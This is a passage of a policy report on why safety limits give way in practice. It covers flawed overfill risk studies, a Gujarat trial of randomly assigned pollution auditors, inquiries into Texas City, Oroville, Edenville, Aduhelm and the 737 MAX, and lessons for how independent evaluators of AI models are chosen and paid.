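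### Errors in real overfill studies

Companies make similar mistakes in studies that decide what equipment they install. In December 2005 a gasoline tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapor exploded. A group of regulators and companies proposed that fuel depots use LOPA to decide how reliable their overfill protection had to be, and operators had until June 2007 to finish. UKOPA (2008), an association of British pipeline operators, noted in a draft paper that regulators had found fundamental errors in a sample of these assessments.

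In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, published by HSE's laboratory, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) closely examined seven of the 15 studies they received. Most of the studies used some data that were unsuitable or very uncertain. Only one tested how much its result would change if an assumption was wrong, and it varied only one number. One company applied a limit of 1 in a million to safety, environmental and financial risks, without making clear what the risk was or whether the limit covered one tank or the whole site.

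Some studies also split a human error into several steps and treated the steps as independent. This can make the estimate far too low. For example, engineers may count two alarms as separate safeguards even though both summon the same operator.

The review can't show that these errors happened because the companies paid for the studies. Consultants did most of the work, and they generally recommended high-integrity overfill protection, which was not the cheap option. Chambers and colleagues also had no studies by independent analysts for comparison. Their review doesn't show how common each error was in the industry, because they chose the seven studies to cover different kinds of site and took the companies' information at face value.

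### Auditors the plant can't choose

A randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of who pays the auditor. Since 1996 the most polluting plants there have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. The rules already limited an auditor to three years in a row at the same plant and allowed the regulator to ban auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then about $480) for an audit, while taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some.

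Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the audit system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned each of those plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings closely matched the engineers'.

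Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, while the engineers found that 59 percent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, low enough to look compliant but not so low as to look suspicious. The next table covers all the pollutants at the end of the second year.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to engineers | Difference |
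|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays the auditor | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Reformed system | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more violations at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest people signing up. It also can't have come from auditors simply having more money, since they would have had that money at all their plants.

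Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, though this result is less certain. A few very dirty plants outside the reform account for part of the difference, and the estimate drops to 0.11 if the researchers cap the most extreme 1 percent of readings. They found no significant increase in the share of readings within the limit. For one measure of organic waste in water, a fall of 0.21 standard deviations would lower the average from 191 to about 148 milligrams per liter, still above the limit of 30.

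The regulator's penalties help explain why the dirtiest plants improved most. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its power in under 10 percent of cases when the plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in over 70 percent when the plant was at more than ten times the limit. Only plants far above the limit had good reason to fear an honest report, so the limit in practice was much looser than the written one.

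### Which part of the reform worked

The trial tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. The pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This is some evidence that the bonus itself had an effect, but it started at all the reformed plants at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the jump.

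The evidence that repeat measurements improved accuracy is weaker. Near the end of the trial, the researchers also sent engineers to check readings at plants under the usual system, and auditors who had recently had a reading checked became more accurate.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, those known for leniency would still win business. If nobody repeated the measurements, a randomly assigned auditor could keep the higher fee and invent the readings, or take a bribe. The argument is persuasive, but the trial does not prove that a cheaper version would fail.

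The trial lasted only two years in one state, and with more time, auditors might have found ways to collude with the engineers who checked them. The regulator was also unusually cooperative. It approved the changes and joined the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, an organization that supports evaluations of public policy. A regulator that didn't want to find violations might get much less from the same reform. The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, under what they warn are strong assumptions.

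### Evaluators for AI

AI companies mostly choose and pay their own outside evaluators, as the Gujarat plants did. An evaluator who wants another contract, or continued access to unreleased models, has a reason to be lenient. A government could instead collect a fee from every developer, assign the evaluators and have a second group repeat some of their tests. Drug companies already pay the FDA a fee whether or not it approves their product.

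This should work best for results that someone else can reproduce. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of harmful requests. A second evaluator could check that figure by running the same requests on the same model, much as the engineers checked a chimney. Nobody can check a yearly probability of catastrophe in this way. A bonus for matching another team's estimate would reward evaluators for guessing that team's answer, even if both teams are wrong.

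Most published work on AI risk doesn't estimate its probability. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that public estimates mostly cover only what a model can do, which is one input to the risk. They suggest that developers could model the risk, independent experts could audit the work, and regulators could compare the result with a tolerance set in advance. This would separate the jobs of estimating the risk, checking the estimate and choosing the limit, though the developer would still make the first estimate.

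Separate groups have disagreed widely when estimating the same AI risk. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among people with a strong forecasting record was 0.38 percent, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. Spread evenly over the period, these are yearly risks of about 1 in 2,600 and 1 in 20,000, so only the experts' estimate would exceed a yearly limit of 1 in 10,000.

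An estimate can also depend on one test of a model. In a 2025 study by the same institute, the median expert in biology or biosecurity put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if AI models could match a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Whoever runs that test and decides whether a model has passed can therefore change the estimated risk fivefold.

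With estimates this uncertain, a company's freedom to choose its evaluator matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator is as likely to overestimate the risk as to underestimate it. A company that can approach three has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one whose estimate is too low. Assigning evaluators at random would stop the company from choosing the low estimate, but it wouldn't make any evaluator's estimate more accurate.

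Regulators could narrow the differences by prescribing a method, as the Dutch government does for chemical plants. Shared assumptions cut the spread for the 10-inch ammonia pipe from 20,000 to 6. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus because the technology changes so quickly. If regulators prescribed a method for AI now, evaluators might agree because they all made the same mistake.

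The Gujarat system also had 42 audit firms in its first year, enough to make random assignment meaningful. Far fewer organizations can test the most advanced AI models, and they need time to learn how each company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for several years where learning about a client is expensive. Even then, honest reports might change little without penalties. The Gujarat regulator could cut off a plant's electricity, but California can't block a model's release on the grounds that an evaluator thinks it too dangerous.

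## Accident investigations: how limits gave way in practice

After a disaster, investigators can read internal emails, test the broken equipment and interview the people who made the decisions. Official inquiries have done this for an oil refinery, two dams, an Alzheimer's drug and an airliner. In four of the five cases the written rules stayed the same, but the limits loosened in practice through the estimates, the checking or the choice of which rule to apply. The written standard became weaker only at Edenville Dam, and that probably made little difference to the outcome.

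### Texas City: a company standard that managers did not apply

On March 23, 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, restarted a unit after maintenance and overfilled a 170-foot tower with flammable liquid. The tower's gauge showed the level falling, and a separate alarm failed. The liquid escaped through relief valves into a drum with a stack open to the air, then shot out of the top. The vapor caught fire, probably when a pickup truck's engine backfired, and the explosion killed 15 people in and around office trailers, the nearest 121 feet from the drum.

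Under its own safety standard, the refinery should have replaced that stack years earlier. Amoco, which owned the refinery until merging with BP in 1999, banned new stacks of this type in 1977. Its standard also required the refinery to replace existing ones with a safer system, such as a flare that burns off the gas, whenever it made major changes. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the report of the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), concludes that this requirement applied at least three times, most clearly in 1997, when Amoco replaced the old drum and stack with similar equipment. BP managers later argued that the requirement did not cover like-for-like replacements, but the standard contained no such exemption.

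The stack stayed in use mainly because of cost. In 1993 Amoco dropped a $400 million project that would have eliminated all such stacks at the refinery. In 2002 engineers designing a flare line for a neighboring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve this unit too. The refinery manager chose a smaller line, which would save $150,000. Connecting the unit would have cost more than the $150,000 saved, but the explosion cost over $1.5 billion. Even a $15 million connection would have paid for itself if it had cut the chance of such an explosion by one percentage point over the life of the equipment.

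These decisions came during years of spending cuts. Capital spending at the Texas City refinery fell by 84 percent between 1992 and 2000. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25 percent. The head of one refinery considered this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target. BP asked for another 25 percent cut for 2005, and Texas City's manager got less than half of that money restored.

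The pressure to cut costs at Texas City came from head office and from comparisons with rivals. The refinery's strategy in 1999 was to cut costs "at an accelerated pace relative to other refiners". Managers also relied on an industry benchmark that compared refineries' costs and reliability but not their protection against major accidents. It showed Texas City spending more on maintenance than similar refineries, so they set a goal of closing the gap. Yet the refinery made over $1 billion in 2004, more than any other in BP, so Rasmussen's picture of firms cutting costs to avoid bankruptcy fits this case poorly.

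An internal BP analysis in 2002 blamed the refinery's poor condition on a decade of reduced maintenance spending. That makes it hard to accept BP's later denial that budget cuts had harmed safety, which was reported in *CSB*, an article about the findings in the trade magazine EHS Today. BP's own accident report did not list the cuts as a root cause.

The refinery had methods for estimating risk, but they did not stop anyone from putting trailers beside the unit that later exploded. A 2003 study listed the site's 80 largest risks without including that unit. Any trailer within 350 feet of a process unit required further analysis, but the staff who reviewed the first trailer did not know how to do it and attached a drawing of the trailer's interior instead. Nobody reviewed the nine trailers that followed.

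OSHA could have intervened before the explosion. It cited a similar stack at the refinery in 1992, but withdrew the citation in a settlement and never checked whether Amoco had done what it agreed to do. After the explosion, OSHA found 301 willful violations and fined BP $21 million, about 2 percent of the refinery's profit the year before.

BP's managers had more information than OSHA but little reason to act on it. Cost targets determined half of the refinery's bonus, while safety, measured by the rate of personal injuries, determined a tenth. That rate was very low, but it mostly reflects everyday accidents rather than the danger of an explosion. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, found serious weaknesses in accident prevention at all five of BP's American refineries.

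### Oroville: cost pressure without a competitor

California's Department of Water Resources owns Oroville Dam, the tallest in the United States. In February 2017 water got through cracks and joints in the concrete floor of the main spillway, lifted a slab and washed away weak rock beneath. Officials then limited the flow down that spillway, partly to protect the power plant, and the lake rose over the emergency spillway for the first time. The hillside below the emergency spillway eroded so fast that officials ordered an evacuation.

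The department has no competitor that could take its customers. State and federal regulators oversaw the dam through inspections and engineering reviews rather than a numerical risk limit. According to the Independent Forensic Team (2018), a group of outside engineers, the department and the regulators all missed the danger for almost 50 years.

The concrete cracked shortly after construction, and so much water ran from the drains beneath it that a 1969 report called the flow "mystifying". Inspectors soon regarded both as normal, much as NASA did with its damaged seals. They often looked at the spillway only from the top, where they could not see the steep section that later failed. The department repaired the concrete five times and treated the work as routine maintenance, so it did not submit the latest repairs to the regulators for approval.

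The department also misjudged the rock. When outside groups questioned the emergency spillway, the department replied in a 2005 memo that the bedrock would not erode. Drilling records attached to the memo showed deeply weathered rock, but the federal regulator, FERC, apparently did not notice the contradiction. A 2009 study assumed that only 3 to 4 feet of material could wash away, although one of its tables listed weathered rock as deep as 36.5 feet.

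In 2014 a review team considered nearly the same failure that happened three years later, but ruled it out because it judged that the failure would not empty the reservoir. The team may have been right about that, but it had defined the danger too narrowly, like the owner in the chlorine example who applies the limit for a whole site to each tank.

Even a public monopoly can be under pressure to save money. The 29 water agencies that pay for the project pushed to keep costs down, and the governor's office routinely refused requests for new staff. The department's engineers also had to compete with outside consultants for work. Their managers kept them on billable projects, which left little time to develop expertise in dams. But the forensic team did not investigate the water agencies' influence in detail, so its report is stronger evidence of misread warnings than of cost-cutting.

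Making the regulators more independent might not have helped. The state dam regulator belongs to the same department that owns Oroville, but the Independent Forensic Team found no sign that it was more lenient there than elsewhere. FERC and the outside consultants were independent and made the same mistake. A second opinion adds little if everyone relies on the same false description of the rock. The team also thinks that probably no real spillway expert ever played a significant part in designing, inspecting or repairing the spillways. A panel reviewed the federal inspection program for FERC (2018), and since 2022 FERC has required periodic reviews that go back to a dam's original design and construction.

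### Edenville: a weaker standard that probably changed little

FERC revoked Edenville Dam's license to generate electricity in September 2018, after its owner, Boyce Hydro, failed to meet federal safety requirements. The agency listed seven concerns, according to Practical Engineering (2021), and the most serious was that the spillways were too small. The dam then came under Michigan's regulator. FERC had required spillways that could pass the probable maximum flood, while Michigan required only half as much capacity. The dam failed on May 19, 2020, and the water destroyed Sanford Dam downstream.

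The lower standard was not the physical cause of the failure. *Investigation of Failures of Edenville and Sanford Dams* (France, Alvi and colleagues, 2022) found that Edenville Dam failed through static liquefaction. Loose, waterlogged sand in the embankment suddenly lost its strength, and part of the dam slid away in less than ten seconds. The builders had left the sand loose in the 1920s, contrary to their own specifications. The lake was about 5.5 feet above normal but still at least a foot below the top of the dam.

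Spillway size still mattered, because the record lake level almost certainly helped to set off the liquefaction. The investigators conclude that spillways large enough for an extreme flood would almost certainly have prevented the failure that year. But Boyce Hydro and two earlier owners had not built them even under the stricter federal standard. The work would have cost $5 million to $10 million, more than the dam's electricity revenue could support. Michigan had regulated the dam for only 20 months when it failed, which left little time to design, finance and build new spillways under any standard.

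The dam might have survived if it had met even Michigan's weaker standard. Engineers had long believed that it could pass about half of the probable maximum flood. In fact it could pass only about a 200-year flood (one with a 1 in 200 chance of happening in any year), and only if the operators opened the gates further than they safely could. The 2020 flood was a 100- to 200-year event. Spillways able to pass half of the probable maximum flood would have kept the lake lower, though nobody knows exactly how low it had to be to prevent the liquefaction.

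Enforcing the limit was a bigger problem than the limit itself. FERC could penalize the owner, but every penalty reduced the money available for repairs. Revoking the license ended the dam's revenue but did not lower the water behind it. FERC could not order the owner to breach the dam except in an emergency. Michigan could, but it was still evaluating the dam. Residents and local governments benefited from the lake through higher property values and tax revenue without paying for the dam. The counties had arranged to buy the dam and pay for improvements, but it failed before they could.

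The strict federal standard may also have drawn attention away from more likely dangers. Engineers concentrated on the most extreme flood and did not carefully study smaller ones. France and colleagues put the yearly chance of the lake rising above the top of the dam at more than 1 in 200, or at least 14 percent over 30 years. They found that flattening or supporting the steep slope that failed would very likely have prevented the liquefaction. The owners could have afforded this repair and had made it elsewhere on the dam, but nobody had analyzed the stability of the section that failed. A regulator that insists on a repair the owner can't afford may protect people less than one that first demands a cheaper repair.

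### Aduhelm: from the harder route to the easier one

The case of Aduhelm, an Alzheimer's drug, though not an accident, shows how a regulator can loosen a standard without rewriting it. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two large trials of Aduhelm after an independent analysis indicated they were unlikely to succeed. Later data from one trial suggested that a high dose slowed the disease, while the other trial showed no benefit. The FDA and Biogen set up a working group to study the results.

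*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a staff report for the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the House Committee on Energy and Commerce, found that the FDA and Biogen then had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges in a year. The FDA did not properly record all of them. The two also wrote a joint briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, which the agency had previously done only for cancer drugs on which there was broad agreement. FDA staff once asked Biogen to move a paragraph written by the agency into Biogen's own section. Even so, none of the advisers voted to recommend standard approval, and the FDA's statisticians also had doubts about the data.

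The FDA considered the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm for standard approval for nine months. In April 2021 an internal council of experts responded unfavorably, and the agency switched to accelerated approval, accepting the removal of amyloid plaque from the brain as a stand-in for a benefit to patients. It reviewed the drug on this basis for three weeks and approved it in June for everyone with Alzheimer's, although the trials had included only people in the early stages.

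The FDA had a serious argument for approving Aduhelm. Patients had no treatment that slowed the disease, and accelerated approval is meant for serious diseases without good treatments, even when a drug's benefit is still uncertain. Later trials of lecanemab, another plaque-removing drug, found that it modestly slowed patients' decline, so the FDA's reasoning about plaque was better than many critics believed. Those trials do not show that Aduhelm worked, and Biogen stopped selling it in 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

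Biogen had a large financial interest in approval. It initially priced the drug at $56,000 a year and estimated that annual revenue could peak at $18 billion. The congressional report documents this interest and the unusually close cooperation, but does not prove that officials approved the drug to help the company. They may have wanted to help desperate patients, or grown attached to a drug they had spent a year discussing with its maker.

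The FDA's advisers could not block the approval, but insurers and health care providers could limit the drug's use. Biogen expected Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, to cover more than 85 percent of the patients. Medicare sharply restricted its coverage, and the Cleveland Clinic and the Department of Veterans Affairs declined to offer the drug, according to the research firm Advisory Board (2023). Each judged the evidence for itself, and Medicare would also have borne much of the cost.

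Public Citizen, a consumer group that had complained about the collaboration, reports that the health department's inspector general opened an inquiry in August 2021. In January 2025, the inspector general published a report raising concerns about the FDA's use of accelerated approval for 3 of the 24 drugs examined, Aduhelm and two others.

### The 737 MAX: a fixed number and a wrong category

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off a system called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. The aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours was in force throughout, but it covers only failures that engineers classify as catastrophic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts much higher frequencies for less serious failures. The table applies these limits to a hypothetical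 fleet of 400 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year.

| Class of failure | Highest accepted frequency per flight-hour | Expected failures in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 12 a year |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 1 in about 8 years |
| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 1 in about 830 years |

Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". It assumed pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. That assumption allowed a design in which one faulty sensor could trigger the system. During development, Boeing also increased the distance MCAS could move the tail's control surface at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5.

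The National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to MCAS along with the other alarms a faulty sensor would set off. A false reading is known to have triggered MCAS on three airline flights. The crew of the first flight recovered with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, and the other two flights crashed. Three flights are too few to give a reliable crash rate, but they leave little doubt that the danger was greater than "major".

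The FAA has too few engineers to do all its certification work, so it relies on manufacturers' employees for much of it. At Boeing, authorized employees could approve documents on the FAA's behalf while on the company's payroll. They had even closer ties to the company than the Gujarat auditors had to the plants that chose and paid them. The House transportation committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic. Several of the authorized employees knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

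Delegation also has advantages, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone at the FAA. Congress kept delegation in a 2020 reform but gave the FAA more control over who may act for it. The embedded evaluators whom Amodei wants in AI companies would need similar inside knowledge, so it matters a great deal who employs them.

Competition played a clearer role here than in the other four cases. Airbus had begun selling a more efficient version of its A320, and Boeing responded by putting new engines on the 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. Boeing also promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if pilots needed simulator training. It therefore had a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor addition that pilots hardly needed to know about.

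After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the aircraft could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If the fleet flew 500 million hours, this would be one crash every 33 million hours, a rate 30 times the limit. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

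### Five failures and no comparison group

The table compares the five cases.

| Case | Who set the limit | Written limit | How it gave way | Money and competition | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas City | The company | Unchanged | Managers did not apply it | Budget cuts, comparison with other refiners | BP's managers, OSHA |
| Oroville | Regulators | Unchanged | Owner and checkers misjudged the rock and the cracks | Cost pressure, no rivals | The owner, either regulator |
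| Edenville | Federal, then state regulator | Weaker after 2018 | Neither regulator got the spillways enlarged | Owner lacked the money | The state, or the counties by paying sooner |
| Aduhelm | Congress and the FDA | Unchanged | The FDA switched to an easier route | Biogen's expected sales | The FDA's leaders |
| 737 MAX | The FAA | Unchanged | Boeing underrated the hazard | Rivalry with Airbus | Boeing's authorized staff, the FAA |

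The cases show that a limit can give way under any of these arrangements, but not how often each one fails, because nobody holds such an inquiry into a refinery that runs safely for 40 years. Suppose investigators find budget cuts before all of five accidents. If 80 percent of all plants had made similar cuts, there would be a 33 percent chance of this result even if cuts had no effect on safety. Some of the problems the inquiries found do seem to have been common. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses at all five BP refineries, and the Oroville team repeatedly describes the dam's owner as typical of large dam owners.

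Hindsight can also make a warning look more prophetic than it was. Eight days before the Texas City explosion, the refinery's safety plan warned that someone would probably be killed at the site within 12 to 18 months. But 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years. If those deaths were separate events, that rate implies a 68 percent chance of at least one death in any 18-month period. The warning shows that managers knew the refinery was dangerous, but not that they foresaw an explosion in the unit that exploded.

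The inquiries are also not fully independent. CSB modeled its Texas City investigation on the one into the Columbia shuttle accident, so it was likely to look for causes in the organization. Both dam reports had the same lead author, John France. When such reports reach similar conclusions, it may be partly because the investigators asked similar questions.

When BP ordered a budget cut in 1999, one refinery's leader refused to make the full cut, while Texas City made nearly all of it. Researchers could begin to test the cut's effects by comparing leaks, overdue inspections and postponed repairs at the two sites before and after it. If these problems worsened only at Texas City, the case against the budget cuts would be much stronger than one based on the explosion alone.
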